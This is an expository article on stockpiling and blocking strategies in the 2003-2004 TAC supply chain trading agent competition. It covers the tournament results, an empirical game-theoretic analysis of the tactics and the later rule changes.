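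Prices after day 0 were still fairly low, but the team thought they would be too high to start a rush, so it did not try to block any later day. Suppose a supplier's only order is Deep Maize's 14,000 units, and on day 1 a rival requests a part with a base price of $1,000, to arrive 100 days later. The supplier has sold 28% of its capacity for that period, so the part costs $640. A rival that repeated its day-0 requests on day 1 could have recovered much of what it had lost. Pardoe and Stone later pointed this out, but their agent did not do it in 2003. The block relied on surprise, and by the next year several entrants had written such a fallback.

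### Why the reputation rule did not stop it

The game's designers discussed blocking requests at length while writing the rules and added a reputation mechanism to discourage them. When an agent refused a supplier's offers, that supplier gave the agent's later requests lower priority.

The penalty came too late to matter much. Deep Maize sent its blocking requests on day 0, before it had refused anything, so any loss of priority applied only on later days. Most rivals did the bulk of their buying on day 0, which left less competition for capacity afterward, and the Michigan team reasoned that a worse place in the queue might then do little harm.

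Refusing offers was also normal, because agents used small requests to find out how busy suppliers were. These probes made up 63% of Deep Maize's requests in the tournament, according to Kiekintveld and colleagues. Deep Maize accepted 29.2% of the offers it received, compared with 21.4% for other agents. Blocking took only 16 of the thousands of requests Deep Maize sent in a game, so if suppliers measured reputation by counting offers, the blocking refusals would barely have changed its reputation.

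Deep Maize did not seem to suffer as a buyer after day 0 either. It paid an average of 68.3% of base price, while its opponents paid 71.9%. These averages cover 28 games, including some from the first semifinal, before it began blocking, but Kiekintveld and colleagues found the same pattern in each round separately.

### 12 August: one heat with the block and one without

The team had never tried the block against other entrants' agents before the first game of the second semifinal, which they watched on the morning of 12 August. The first big delivery arrived on day 29 of the game. Any agent that had counted on its first-day orders had to play on without them. Soon after the middle of the game, someone wrote "why we can't get hard disks?" in the competition's chat room and asked whether the administrator was around.

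Deep Maize was in heat 1. In heat 2 nobody used its tactic, and Pardoe and Stone write that all six agents there placed some form of large first-day order. The average profits, in millions of dollars, were:

| Place | Heat 1 (blocking) | Profit | Heat 2 (no blocking) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RedAgent | 25.09 | Botticelli | −4.83 |
| 2 | Deep Maize | 15.28 | WhiteBear | −9.58 |
| 3 | PackaTAC | 8.70 | TacTex | −15.54 |
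| 4 | PSUTAC | −1.56 | Sirish | −20.21 |
| 5 | TAC-o-matic | −13.50 | MinneTAC | −24.98 |
| 6 | HarTAC | −32.95 | UMBCTAC | −29.91 |

HarTAC came last because it lost $364 million in one game where it had connection trouble. Without that game, it would have averaged a profit of $8.46 million. Estelle and colleagues leave the game out when they compare the heats, which raises Heat 1's average profit per agent from about $0.2 million to $7.02 million. Leaving it out seems right, since the connection trouble had nothing to do with how agents bought parts.

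Every agent in heat 2 lost money, and the average loss was $17.51 million. TacTex and Botticelli had each averaged about $30 million in the second seeding round, less than a month earlier.

The agents in heat 2 ordered an average of 70,744 units of each component from each supplier through their day-0 requests, or 64% of what a supplier could make in the whole game at nominal capacity. Across all 16 pairings of supplier and component, that is about 1.13 million parts, enough for about 283,000 PCs at four parts each. If demand stayed at its minimum of 80 requests a day, customers would ask for only about 184,000 PCs over the game (80 requests × 10.5 PCs × 219 days). The six agents had therefore committed to about 50% more parts than they could use at minimum demand, before they knew what demand would be.

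In heat 1 the figure was 27,377 units, or parts for about 110,000 PCs, including the parts Deep Maize bought for itself. The agents could have sold all of those PCs even in the slowest year, and they could order more parts if demand turned out to be high.

A glut can't fully explain heat 2's losses, because at average demand customers would ask for about 450,000 PCs, far more than the first-day orders covered. The draw for delivery dates also hurt agents. Pardoe and Stone report that agents in this heat rarely had enough components to start production before about day 50, and often still could not produce on day 100. TacTex was often short of one kind of part for much of a game and then finished with a surplus of it. Such an agent could lose money even when there were plenty of customers.

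### The final, and why RedAgent won

The top three from each heat played 16 games on 13 August. RedAgent won with an average profit of $11.61 million. Deep Maize came second with $9.47 million, followed by TacTex (5.02), Botticelli (3.33), PackaTAC (−1.68) and WhiteBear (−3.45).

After heat 2, TacTex's designers had changed the agent overnight to order fewer parts at the start and to reject more of the offers that looked unusable. When the unexpected block came, each change made the other more harmful. TacTex received few useful offers, and it turned down many of those because it assumed that it would never get the other parts needed to build a PC. It could probably have bought those parts over the next few days at somewhat higher prices, but its ordinary buying routine took several days to start. That routine also looked only 50 days ahead, and suppliers were often already full for that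 period. Only one finalist bought fewer components than TacTex.

RedAgent depended much less on a single day. Zawadzki (2005), in *An Analysis of RedAgent's Market-based Appoach to Supply Chain Management*, describes it as a collection of small programs that traded with one another in internal markets. Each type of component was managed by one program, which projected sales forward from their recent average and sent requests to every available supplier if stock was due to fall below ten days' expected sales. Each request was for at most 3,000 units, about a third the size of TacTex's largest. If a request failed, the projected shortage would remain the next day and the program would presumably send another, so the McGill team did not have to foresee a block for this to work.

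RedAgent also sold well. It built PCs before it had orders for them, and because storage was free in 2003, it could keep enough in stock to respond to almost any customer. Pardoe and Stone cite the McGill team's analysis of the final, in which RedAgent bid on more requests than any other agent and sold at clearly higher average prices. It seemed willing to hold on to PCs when prices were low. Zawadzki, also drawing on the McGill team's work, writes that RedAgent could offer the lowest prices for every model. Both may be true, since an agent with a large stock can choose between undercutting its rivals and waiting for better prices. For the final, the average selling price is more useful to know because it directly affects profit.

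Deep Maize had no comparable advantage on the buying side. Over the tournament, it paid an average of 61.5% of base price for its parts, and its opponents paid 61.2%. It bought a smaller share of its parts on day 0 (37.2%, against 49.0%) but made up for it with better prices later. The block moved more of the game's buying to later days, which suited Deep Maize but suited RedAgent at least as well. RedAgent's average profit rose from $12.75 million in the first semifinal to $25.09 million in the second, where it first faced the block.

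### How far the results support the block

Wellman and colleagues conclude that blocking raised profits for the whole field as well as for Deep Maize. Their most striking evidence from the tournament is the contrast between the two heats of 12 August, but the heats differed in other ways besides the block. Heat 1 included PackaTAC, which Dahlgren and Wurman had built to keep stocks low, while heat 2 consisted entirely of stockpilers, so heat 1 would probably have had smaller first-day orders even without a block. Customer demand also varied from game to game.

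The figures for all the live rounds allow some better comparisons. Orders are the average number of units of each component that agents ordered from each supplier through day-0 requests, and profits are in millions of dollars per agent.

| Round | Games | Deep Maize | Orders | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First semifinal, heat 1 | 9 | absent | 59,390 | 2.97 |
| First semifinal, heat 2 | 9 | present, not blocking | 46,989 | −3.05 |
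| Second semifinal, heat 1 | 8 | blocking | 27,377 | 7.02 |
| Second semifinal, heat 2 | 9 | absent | 70,744 | −17.51 |
| Final | 16 | blocking | 27,172 | 4.05 |

The effect on orders is hard to dispute. Botticelli, WhiteBear and TacTex came to the final from the heat with the largest first-day orders, but orders in the final were as low as in the other heat. TacTex had independently reduced its orders, but that can't explain a fall of more than 60%. The true effect is probably larger than the table shows, since network faults stopped Deep Maize from blocking in one game of the semifinal and two of the final.

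The effect on profits is less certain. All three of those agents did better in the final than in heat 2, and TacTex did better by more than $20 million a game, even though the block had badly disrupted its buying. But five of the six finalists had also met in heat 1 of the first semifinal, without Deep Maize, and that heat is probably the closest match to the final. Orders there were more than twice as large, but average profit was only about $1 million lower. (The match is still rough, because that heat rotated nine agents, including three of the weakest.)

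Estelle and colleagues also pooled all the games. Agents made an average of $3.97 million in games with blocking and lost an average of $4.02 million in games without it. The difference was only marginally statistically significant, because there were few games and profits varied widely. It also comes mostly from the nine games of the second semifinal's heat 2. Without them, the average for unblocked games is a profit of about $1.8 million, and the gap shrinks from $8 million to about $2 million. Those games arguably belong in the comparison, since they are the ones in which everyone stockpiled, which the block was meant to prevent, but they involve only six particular agents playing on one day.

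In the three games where network faults stopped the block, agents made about $12.5 million each (calculated from the published averages), far more than when the block went through. This counts against the Michigan team's account, but three games are weak evidence, particularly if demand was high or if the fault made Deep Maize a weaker competitor for the rest of the game.

The evidence that blocking helped Deep Maize itself is also mixed. Estelle and colleagues point out that it came fourth in its heat without blocking and second in the final with it, against presumably stronger opponents. But its average profit fell from $10.51 million in the heat to $9.47 million in the final. They have a better answer to the suggestion that Deep Maize's presence alone made games more profitable. In the first semifinal, when it was not blocking, its heat was the less profitable of the two.

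Demand had the clearest effect on profits. When the team plotted each game's average profit against its average number of customer requests, profits rose with demand whether or not Deep Maize had blocked, but less steeply when it had. Blocked games were more profitable than unblocked ones when demand was low and less profitable when it was very high. One would expect this if the block worked mainly by preventing early commitments, which reduced agents' profits in low-demand games and increased them in high-demand ones. Whether blocking raised average profits therefore depended on the mix of low-demand and high-demand games, so the team corrected the tournament results for demand and then ran its own games, using variants of Deep Maize in place of the other entrants' agents.

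## Testing whether stockpiling was rational

### Correcting profits for demand

Any way of buying parts looks bad in a set of games with few customers. Differences in demand would even out over enough games, but each game took an hour to play. Estelle and colleagues therefore estimated the profit a set of games would have produced if demand had been typical, and called this figure demand-adjusted profit.

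They plotted each game's average profit per agent against its average number of customer requests a day, and fitted a straight line to the points. The line predicts a profit for every level of demand. They then averaged those predictions over all the levels the game can produce, weighting each by its probability:

demand-adjusted profit = sum of (predicted profit at each demand level × probability of that level)

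The probabilities come from the team's 200,000 simulations of the demand process, which also gave the mean of 196 requests a day. Playing that many full games would have taken 22.8 years.

When the line is straight, the weighted average equals the line's value at the mean. Suppose a few slow games averaged 150 requests a day and a loss of $6 million per agent, and the line rises by $0.2 million for each extra daily request. At the mean of 196 requests, the line is $9.2 million higher (46 × 0.2), so the demand-adjusted profit is $3.2 million.

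The true relationship may not be linear. The six factories can build at most about 2,400 PCs a day, so in the busiest games extra customers can push up prices but not the number of PCs sold. Many games fall near the top or bottom of the demand range, where a bend would matter most. Estelle and colleagues accepted some bias from using a straight line because the adjustment removed so much random variation from their small samples.

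They first applied the method to the tournament. Agents lost an average of $4.02 million in the 30 live games without a block, and the adjustment reduces this loss to $1.41 million. In the 21 games with a block, it raises the average profit from $3.97 million to $5.20 million. Both averages rose, so both sets of games must have had slightly fewer customers than normal. The gap between the averages shrinks from $8.0 million to $6.6 million, which means luck with demand explains only a small part of it. The adjustment cannot correct for differences in which agents were playing.

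### Three versions of Deep Maize

To separate day-0 buying from everything else, the Michigan team ran its own games between versions of Deep Maize. It used three:

- **A** (aggressive) requests large quantities of components from every supplier on day 0.
- **B** (baseline) treats day 0 like any other day, and requests enough parts for the demand it expects plus its usual reserve.
- **P** (preemptive) sends the blocking orders that Deep Maize used in the tournament.

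Wellman says in *Exploring Trading Strategy Spaces*, a set of slides from about 2005, that the versions differed only in what they bought on day 0. They used the same forecasts, production planning and sales methods, so any difference in earnings between versions A and B over many games had to come from day-0 buying or chance.

In this approach, now called empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers estimate a table of payoffs by simulation and then look for equilibria in it. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (Kiekintveld, 2008) traces an early version to a 2002 study of automated auctions and pricing by Walsh and colleagues. The technique was still new when the Michigan team used it on the supply chain game. A survey, *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), cites work on subjects ranging from auctions to the removal of space debris.

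Six agents with three strategies each can produce 3⁶ = 729 line-ups, but only the number of agents playing each strategy matters, which reduces these to 28 profiles. With no blockers, the six agents can split between the other two strategies in seven ways. With one blocker, the remaining five can split in six ways, and each additional blocker reduces the number by one, so the total is 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28.

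The team ran about 30 games for each profile, and at least 30 for those it used to compare A with B. At an hour per game, 30 games for each of the 28 profiles would take 840 hours, or five weeks of continuous play on one server. For each profile, the team calculated the demand-adjusted profit of an agent playing each strategy.

### Reading an equilibrium from the payoffs

The profile with four As and two Bs is an equilibrium if no agent could earn more by being the only one to switch strategies. If an A switched to B, the game would have three As and three Bs, so the A would gain only if a B earns more in that profile than an A earns in the present one. If a B switched to A, there would be five As and one B, so the B would gain only if an A earns more there than a B earns at present.

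An agent that switches changes the market for everyone, including itself, so comparing what the As and the Bs earn in the same game doesn't show whether a B would earn more by switching. Even if the As earn more than the Bs, a B that became an A could worsen the glut so much that it earned less than before.

Without a blocker, the only pure equilibrium, where each agent sticks to a single strategy, was four As and two Bs. From this, we can work out which choice was better against any number of stockpiling rivals. Six Bs is not an equilibrium, so an agent with no stockpiling rivals must gain by stockpiling. One A and five Bs is not an equilibrium either. The previous step showed that the lone A has no reason to switch, so a B must gain by stockpiling too. The same reasoning shows that stockpiling was also better against two or three stockpiling rivals.

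If all six agents stockpile, the result is not an equilibrium, so an agent with five stockpiling rivals must gain by buying as needed. When five agents stockpile and one buys as needed, that one therefore has no reason to switch. This is not an equilibrium either, so one of the stockpilers, each of which has four stockpiling rivals, must gain by switching. Stockpiling was thus the better choice for an agent with up to three stockpiling rivals, and buying as needed was better for an agent with four or five.

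### What stockpiling cost the group

Each additional agent that stockpiled (strategy A) instead of playing B lowered the six agents' combined demand-adjusted profit by $20.9 million on average. When an agent switched from B to A against three or fewer stockpilers, its own profit rose, so its five rivals must together have lost more than $20.9 million, an average of over $4 million each.

The team also found an equilibrium in which all six agents use the same mixed strategy, stockpiling with probability 0.82. On average, 4.9 of the six agents stockpile, and each agent's expected loss is $9.59 million. Stockpiling and not stockpiling have the same expected result, so no agent can do better by changing that probability.

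The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the agents would have gained from restraint. If each A always costs the group $20.9 million, and the agents lose an average of $9.59 million with 4.9 As, then six Bs would have earned about $7.5 million each, and six As would have lost about $13 million each. Agents in the all-stockpiling heat of the 2003 semifinal lost an average of $17.51 million, though the programs were different and demand was left to chance.

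Kiekintveld, who was on the Michigan team, later described the stockpilers as "rational (in a limited sense)" but mutually destructive. The experiment supports this for the first few agents to stockpile. The team's games also indicate that it was not an equilibrium for every agent to stockpile, although in July 2003 its members had feared that the field was rushing towards one.

It also contradicts part of their reasoning from the rules, that stockpiling would become more compelling as more agents did it because latecomers would face higher prices. Wellman also recalls expecting before the finals that an agent facing stockpilers could only make a profit by stockpiling even more. Latecomers did face higher prices, but beyond a certain point other effects evidently outweighed them. An agent that waited could buy less in a slow year, and it avoided paying for parts it could not use until another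 part arrived months later.

### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe episodes like this one as a prisoner's dilemma. Ulrich, who helped develop the 2005 version of TacTex, does so in passing in *An Analysis of the 2005 TAC SCM Finals*, and presents the block as a way out of the kind of mutually unprofitable situation such dilemmas produce.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other players choose. When everyone follows it, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. The invented game between Ann and Bob earlier is a prisoner's dilemma.

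The supply chain game met the second condition, since six agents that bought as needed would have made money and agents in equilibrium lost it. It did not meet the first, because A was not dominant. Some agents had reason to stockpile, but an agent facing four or five stockpilers did better not to. In this respect the game was more like chicken, where each driver wants to swerve if the other will not.

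In a prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns less by holding back, so a selfish player does best to join in. In the Michigan games, however, the fifth and sixth agents could earn more by holding back. If the same were true of the tournament agents, any one of the six in the all-stockpiling heat could have increased its profit by buying less on day 0.

Still, the label roughly describes how agents would tend to behave. When each agent stockpiles with probability 0.82, an agent faces four or five stockpilers in about 78% of games, where stockpiling is the worse choice, and three or fewer in the other 22%, where it is the better one. The two choices earn the same overall only if the average gain from stockpiling in the less crowded games is about 3.5 times the average loss in the crowded ones. An agent that stockpiled without knowing what its rivals would do therefore risked a fairly small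 loss for a chance at a much larger gain.

Tournament rankings could have made stockpiling even more attractive. Kiekintveld warns that competitions may lead teams to care about their ranking rather than profit alone. A team can win while losing money, as Botticelli did in the all-stockpiling heat. If an agent joins many other stockpilers and lowers the group's total profit by $20.9 million, its average rival loses more than it does as long as its own share of the loss is less than about $3.5 million. An agent that wanted only to finish ahead of the others might then stockpile however many rivals did the same, which would bring the game much closer to a true prisoner's dilemma.

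### Adding a blocker

The team then repeated the comparison between A and B with one of the six agents always playing P. The number of stockpilers no longer had a statistically significant effect on total profit. The gap between the profits of A and B in the same profile typically fell from about $10 million without a blocker to about $1 million with one. The average variance in profits between agents also fell by a factor of about ten.

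A stockpiler whose day-0 requests fail has to buy parts later, as B does, so it makes sense that A and B earned similar amounts. The epsilon bounds measure how similar. Suppose all the agents choosing between A and B stockpile with the same probability, whatever it is. One of them could then gain up to $10.6 million by choosing differently if there is no blocker, but at most $0.97 million if there is one.

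There were three pure equilibria with a blocker, in which zero, two or four of the other five agents stockpiled. Working backwards as before gives the better choice for an agent against each number of stockpiling rivals:

| Stockpiling rivals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No blocker** | A | A | A | A | B | B |
| **One blocker** | B | A | B | A | B | not possible |

Without a blocker, the answer changes once, at a point where one could expect a glut to set in, but with a blocker it changes every time another rival stockpiles. No obvious feature of the game would produce these repeated changes, but random variation would if A and B were about equally good. Which profiles came out as equilibria therefore means little. The more reliable finding is that the choice between A and B hardly mattered.

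Profits, on the other hand, changed a great deal. Wellman's slides give the symmetric equilibria for each version of the game, with profits in millions of dollars per agent:

| Choices available | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of P | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, no blocker | 0.82 | 0.18 | – | −9.59 |
| A or B, one blocker | 0.3 | 0.7 | – | 5.92 |
| A or B, one blocker | 0.99 | 0.01 | – | 7.01 |
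| A, B or P | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 5.78 |

(Estelle and colleagues print 0.03 where the slides have 0.3. One of these must be a slip, but with payoffs so close together it makes little difference which.)

A blocker thus raised the equilibrium profit of each agent it blocked by more than $15 million. That is over twice the $6.6 million gap in the tournament results, perhaps because several tournament games without a blocker included agents that bought cautiously on day 0. Profits were slightly higher in the equilibrium where nearly every agent tried to stockpile than in the one where most did not, so trying to stockpile did the group no harm as long as the attempts failed.

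### Would a selfish agent choose to block?

All this would matter less if blocking lost money for the agent that did it, since no team would enter an agent that took a loss to help its rivals. The tournament evidence on whether blocking lost money was mixed.

The team found four pure equilibria among the 28 profiles of the full game with all three strategies, and each included between one and three blockers. The profile with four As and two Bs was no longer an equilibrium. No agent in it could gain by switching between A and B, so at least one must have been able to gain by switching to P. In the Michigan games, an agent could therefore benefit by blocking in the situation that the rush would otherwise have led to.

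In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent blocks with probability 0.58, so an average game has about 3.5 blockers and only about one game in 180 has none. A blocker earns the same $5.78 million as everyone else. The Michigan results suggest that many other teams would have blocked too if they had known about the tactic and judged it only by their own profit. In the 2003 finals, only Deep Maize used it, and its rivals had no time to respond.

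### How much three strategies can show

The experiment could compare only the strategies the team included. Each extra strategy makes the table much larger. Four strategies would produce 84 profiles, and ten would produce 5,005. Playing 30 games for each of those 5,005 profiles would take one server about 17 years.

Kiekintveld explains that if an agent can gain by leaving a profile when it has three strategies to choose from, it can gain at least as much when it has thousands. A profile that fails this test in the small game therefore fails in the full game as well. The experiment's best-supported result is that if all six agents had begun with the restrained buying of Deep Maize's baseline, that restraint would not have lasted long, assuming that 30 games per profile were enough to get the payoffs about right.

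Passing the test supports a weaker conclusion, because some untested strategy might make the profile unstable. In the experiment, the profile of four As and two Bs was stable until the team added a third strategy. The equilibria that include blockers could fail in the same way. The three versions of Deep Maize differed only on day 0, so none had a special plan for repeating failed orders on day 1. Agents with such a plan might have brought back the rush despite a blocker.

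Strategy A was also only one way of stockpiling. The tournament agents varied widely in how much they ordered and the delivery dates they requested. HarTAC, according to Wellman's July 2003 notes, asked each supplier for 4,000 units of each component by day 10, another 3,000 by day 20 and 8,000 more by day 30, enough for 60,000 PCs. Stockpiling could easily have stopped paying at a different point if the orders had been smaller or better timed, so the exact figure of four stockpilers should not be taken too seriously.

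Using the same agent throughout made the comparison clean, but it probably also made stockpiling look worse than it was for other teams. B made full use of Deep Maize's demand forecasts. A had the same forecasts but less use for them, and it lacked the routines that TacTex's designers had written for choosing offers and planning around late parts. For a team with weaker forecasts and a better stockpiler, ordering heavily on day 0 might have been the right choice against any number of rivals, and the game could have been a prisoner's dilemma.

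The experimenters were also competitors who had invented the blocking order and finished second with it, and their finding that it helped everybody made the tactic look public-spirited. Estelle and colleagues partly answer this concern by pointing out that someone else designed the game, which avoids "the kinds of bias that often doom research projects to success". But they designed all three strategies. In their favour, they reported several results that do not fit their account neatly, including that there was no equilibrium in which all six agents stockpile and that blocked games had lower profits when demand was very high.

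An obvious next step would have been to repeat the experiment with agents written by different teams. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) applied the method to several teams' agents from the 2005 and 2006 tournaments. But the organisers had rewritten the suppliers' rules before those tournaments, and the agents no longer had the same reason to buy a year's parts on day 0.

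## The 2004 rule changes and the tournament that followed

The rush on day 0 had made the 2003 game less useful for research on scheduling a factory, pricing bids and managing stock. To discourage buying on day 0 in the 2004 game, the designers gave suppliers a new pricing policy, divided customers into segments and introduced a charge for storage, according to Kiekintveld and colleagues.

### Three changes to the rules

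In 2003, a huge order on day 0 cost no more per unit than a small one. He, Rogers and colleagues report in *Designing and Evaluating an Adaptive Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management Applications*, their paper on the University of Southampton's agent, that in 2004 the price rose with the quantity an agent requested. As an illustration, if suppliers kept the 2003 formula but counted each new order as already booked, a day-0 request for 2,000 units due in 100 days would use 4% of the supplier's capacity over that period and cost 52% of the base price per unit. A request for 25,000 units would use half the capacity and cost 75% of the base price per unit.

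In practice, the discount on day 0 remained large. One 2004 finalist, UMTac-04, ordered 85% of its processors (CPUs) on day 0 and the rest on day 1. It paid an average of 56% of the base price for them, compared with 50% on day 0 in 2003.

The second change split PCs into low, middle and high ranges, and customer demand for each range now followed its own random path (He, Rogers and colleagues, *Designing a Successful Trading Agent for Supply Chain Management*). Presumably this was meant to make a first-day order harder to get right, since an agent had to guess which PCs customers would want as well as how many. But it may also have made stockpiling safer, because strong demand for cheap PCs could offset weak demand for expensive ones. If three equal segments each varied as much, relative to their size, as the whole market had in 2003, the standard deviation of a game's average demand would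 fall from about 77 requests a day to about 45.

The storage charge was the most direct of the three measures. Agents now paid a yearly percentage of the value of the components and PCs they held. However, the charge applied only to goods in stock, so an agent could avoid much of it by asking on day 0 for deliveries spread over the year.

### A fivefold increase during the competition

The 2004 tournament had 32 entrants, up from 20 the year before, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon organizes supply chain trading agent competition* (2004). After two weeks of qualifying games and two of seeding games, the top 24 advanced to the final rounds at Columbia University in New York from 20 to 22 July.

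Day-0 orders were still very high in the qualifying round, so the organisers multiplied the storage charge by five for the rest of the competition. The new charge averaged 100% of a part's value a year, which implies that the old one averaged about 20%. At 20%, keeping a $1,000 part for 100 of the game's 220 days costs about $91. At 100% it costs about $455, which would cancel most of the $500 saved by buying the part at half price.

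Even so, in games where nobody blocked, agents ordered 14% more components through day-0 requests in 2004 than in 2003. The average for such games in the 2003 live rounds was about 59,000 units of each component from each supplier. If that is the right baseline, the 2004 average was about 67,000, or roughly 61% of what a supplier could make in the whole game.

Orders might have risen even further without the charge, since many teams had discovered stockpiling only partway through the 2003 tournament, while entrants in 2004 could prepare for it from the start. But the charge clearly failed to bring orders down to the level the organisers wanted. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006) write in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, which uses simulations to study such rule changes, that the measures "proved insufficient".

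The Southampton team's reasoning helps explain why. Its agent, SouthamptonSCM, had to weigh storage costs against the risk of running out of parts, since suppliers often delivered late. In practice games, the team found that a fairly large order on day 0 was still profitable and worked best when it just covered the agent's needs in a low-demand game. SouthamptonSCM asked for 2,000 units by day 10, 2,000 by day 25, 2,500 by day 40, 3,500 by day 70 and 5,000 by day 110. Spreading out the deliveries let it use many of the parts soon after they arrived, which kept storage costs low.

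He and colleagues also ran controlled games under the 2004 rules. They used SouthamptonSCM, variants of it that differed only in how they priced PCs, and simple agents supplied by the organisers that bought parts only after winning an order. All the Southampton versions stockpiled, and they did much better than the simple agents. But when the team raised the number of stockpilers from three to four and then five, every type of agent did worse. Deliveries were delayed, and in some games SouthamptonSCM's factory stood idle for about 20 days. Because the simple agents were also weaker in other ways, we can't tell from these games how much of the Southampton agents' advantage came from buying early. The decline as stockpilers were added is more informative, and it resembles what the Michigan team had found under the 2003 rules.

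In the final, storage charges averaged $7.6 million per agent per game, and profit averaged only $1.7 million. For the three most successful agents, storage charges equaled 9% to 13% of what they spent on parts, a substantial cost but still much less than the discount available on day 0.

### How FreeAgent blocked its rivals

Deep Maize's 2003 blocking order no longer worked because it relied on cheap partial offers, which the new pricing policy made very expensive. A partial offer takes all the capacity a supplier has free before the requested date, so if the price rises with order size, the price of a partial offer will be close to the maximum. Under the imagined formula above, it would be the full base price.

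An agent could still block its rivals by refusing the offers altogether, because suppliers reserved capacity until it replied. But it would then have to buy its own parts later, at higher prices and with a bad reputation among suppliers.

FreeAgent, which won the 2004 tournament, reduced this risk by blocking only some of the parts. Like most of its rivals, it bought large numbers of CPUs at low prices on day 0. CPUs make up about half the cost of a PC's components on average. FreeAgent used its day-0 requests for motherboards, memory and disks only to block, and bought those parts over the rest of the game. It paid an average of 88% of base price for them, while its rivals paid between 61% and 71%.

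A shortage of memory alone could leave an agent with a warehouse full of unusable CPUs. Blocking the cheaper parts could therefore do almost as much damage as blocking the expensive ones, and it cost FreeAgent less when it bought its own. Zhang traces this weakness to the suppliers, whose output did not respond to demand or prices, so an agent could corner the market in a single component. Zhang says this was typically the cheapest one.

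The pattern of orders in the final fits this account. The table shows what percentage of each kind of part each agent ordered at different times in a game, and the price it paid as a percentage of base price. "Other parts" are motherboards, memory and disks.

| Agent | CPUs ordered on day 0 | Other parts, day 0 | Other parts, day 1 | Other parts, later | Price of CPUs | Price of other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
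| FreeAgent | 61 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 60 | 88 |
| Mr.UMBC | 57 | 29 | 47 | 24 | 61 | 71 |
| UMTac-04 | 85 | 39 | 60 | 1 | 56 | 61 |
| Botticelli | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 74 | 70 |
| Deep Maize | 90 | 46 | 2 | 52 | 58 | 65 |
| SouthamptonSCM | 81 | 54 | 38 | 7 | 58 | 71 |

Four of FreeAgent's rivals bought parts on day 0. On average they ordered 78% of their CPUs that day but only 42% of their other parts. Mr.UMBC had also sent large blocking requests for some of the other parts, but it gave them low priority and they probably had little effect.

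### How the other finalists responded

The six finalists played 14 games. The next table gives their average results per game, with selling prices as a percentage of a PC's base price.

| Agent | Profit ($ million) | PCs sold | Selling price | Storage ($ million) | Unsold CPUs | Unsold other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | 10.28 | 54,660 | 90 | 7.14 | 3,516 | 5,956 |
| Mr.UMBC | 8.65 | 56,748 | 83 | 8.39 | 713 | 15,769 |
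| UMTac-04 | 6.52 | 56,341 | 74 | 8.97 | 1,832 | 2,588 |
| Botticelli | 0.44 | 17,290 | 81 | 0.39 | 475 | 1,497 |
| Deep Maize | −5.12 | 33,166 | 92 | 9.59 | 12,153 | 10,200 |
| SouthamptonSCM | −10.41 | 41,798 | 85 | 11.34 | 13,651 | 43,922 |

Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 defended themselves by sending large requests again on day 1 when their day-0 requests failed. By then FreeAgent had refused its offers, and most of the suppliers' capacity was free. Prices were still fairly low, so both agents ended up in much the same position as if their first requests had worked. UMTac-04 had ordered 99% of its other parts by the end of day 1 and paid less for them than any other agent in the final.

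Botticelli also made large requests on day 0 but accepted none of the offers and bought much later in the game. Its parts arrived on day 160 on average, so it missed most of the year's sales. It made a small profit and came fourth, ahead of two agents that had bought more than they could use.

Deep Maize now stockpiled parts, and its tournament version asked for 11,800 units of each component from each supplier on day 0, spread over several delivery dates. Most of the CPUs arrived, but many of the other parts did not. Like FreeAgent, Deep Maize bought the missing parts gradually over the rest of the game, but it was not willing to pay as much as FreeAgent did. This saved money on each part but left Deep Maize with CPUs that it could not build into PCs. About 27% of its CPUs were still unsold at the end of the game. CPUs made up roughly half of the $48.3 million it spent on parts, so the unsold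 ones cost it at least $6 million, more than its average loss.

SouthamptonSCM came first in its semifinal but last in the final. According to He and colleagues, it did badly because rivals sent huge requests on day 0, which sometimes delayed its parts until as late as day 70 and left it with little to sell. Delays can't be the whole explanation. The delivery dates it requested on day 0 averaged day 64, weighted by quantity, and its parts arrived on day 69 on average, earlier than any other finalist's. It also sold more PCs than Deep Maize or Botticelli.

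The larger problem was that SouthamptonSCM had the wrong mixture of parts. It placed large orders on day 1, but the quantities of different components didn't match, and Kiekintveld and colleagues found that it failed to correct this later in the game. About a quarter of everything it bought went unsold, which cost it around $17 million per game. To beat the block, an agent therefore had to check which parts it had failed to get and order those, as well as reordering on day 1.

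### What separated the top three

FreeAgent, Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 sold similar numbers of PCs, and each won about a third of the orders it bid for. But FreeAgent took in about $1,810 per PC, compared with about $1,660 for Mr.UMBC and $1,480 for UMTac-04. Kiekintveld and colleagues consider these price differences a major reason why the three finished in that order.

They compared the conditions in which each agent sold, treating each PC model on each day as a separate market. Prices were higher when it was earlier in the game, customers wanted more PCs, fewer agents were bidding, or manufacturers had fewer finished PCs in stock. These four factors accounted for 65% of the variation in market prices. UMTac-04 sold later than FreeAgent on average, in markets with less demand and far more unsold PCs. UMTac-04 had also ordered nearly all its parts by day 1, so it had little room to cut back when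 the market weakened. FreeAgent ordered 34% of its CPUs and 95% of its other parts from day 2 onwards.

But FreeAgent spent about $290 more on parts per PC sold than UMTac-04 did, which used up most of the $330 difference in selling price. Over a game, its revenue minus the cost of parts was only $1.75 million higher than UMTac-04's. It also paid $1.83 million less for storage, partly because it bought its other parts in small batches and held less stock. Storage mattered even more against Mr.UMBC, accounting for $1.25 million of FreeAgent's $1.63 million lead. The storage charge, which was meant to discourage buying on day 0, thus helped an agent that had used day 0 to block its rivals and then bought most of its cheaper parts gradually during the game.

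## Whether a higher storage charge could have worked

By the end of the 2004 tournament, the storage charge averaged 100% of a part's value a year, yet agents were still ordering more on day 0 than they had in 2003. The charge may have been too low, or the teams may not have had time to adjust to it. In analyzing the tournament, Kiekintveld and colleagues simulated the game with charges from zero to 200% a year. *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik et al.), in which the same three researchers developed the method, concludes that "no reasonable parameter settings" would have been likely to stop the stockpiling.

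### The designer moves first

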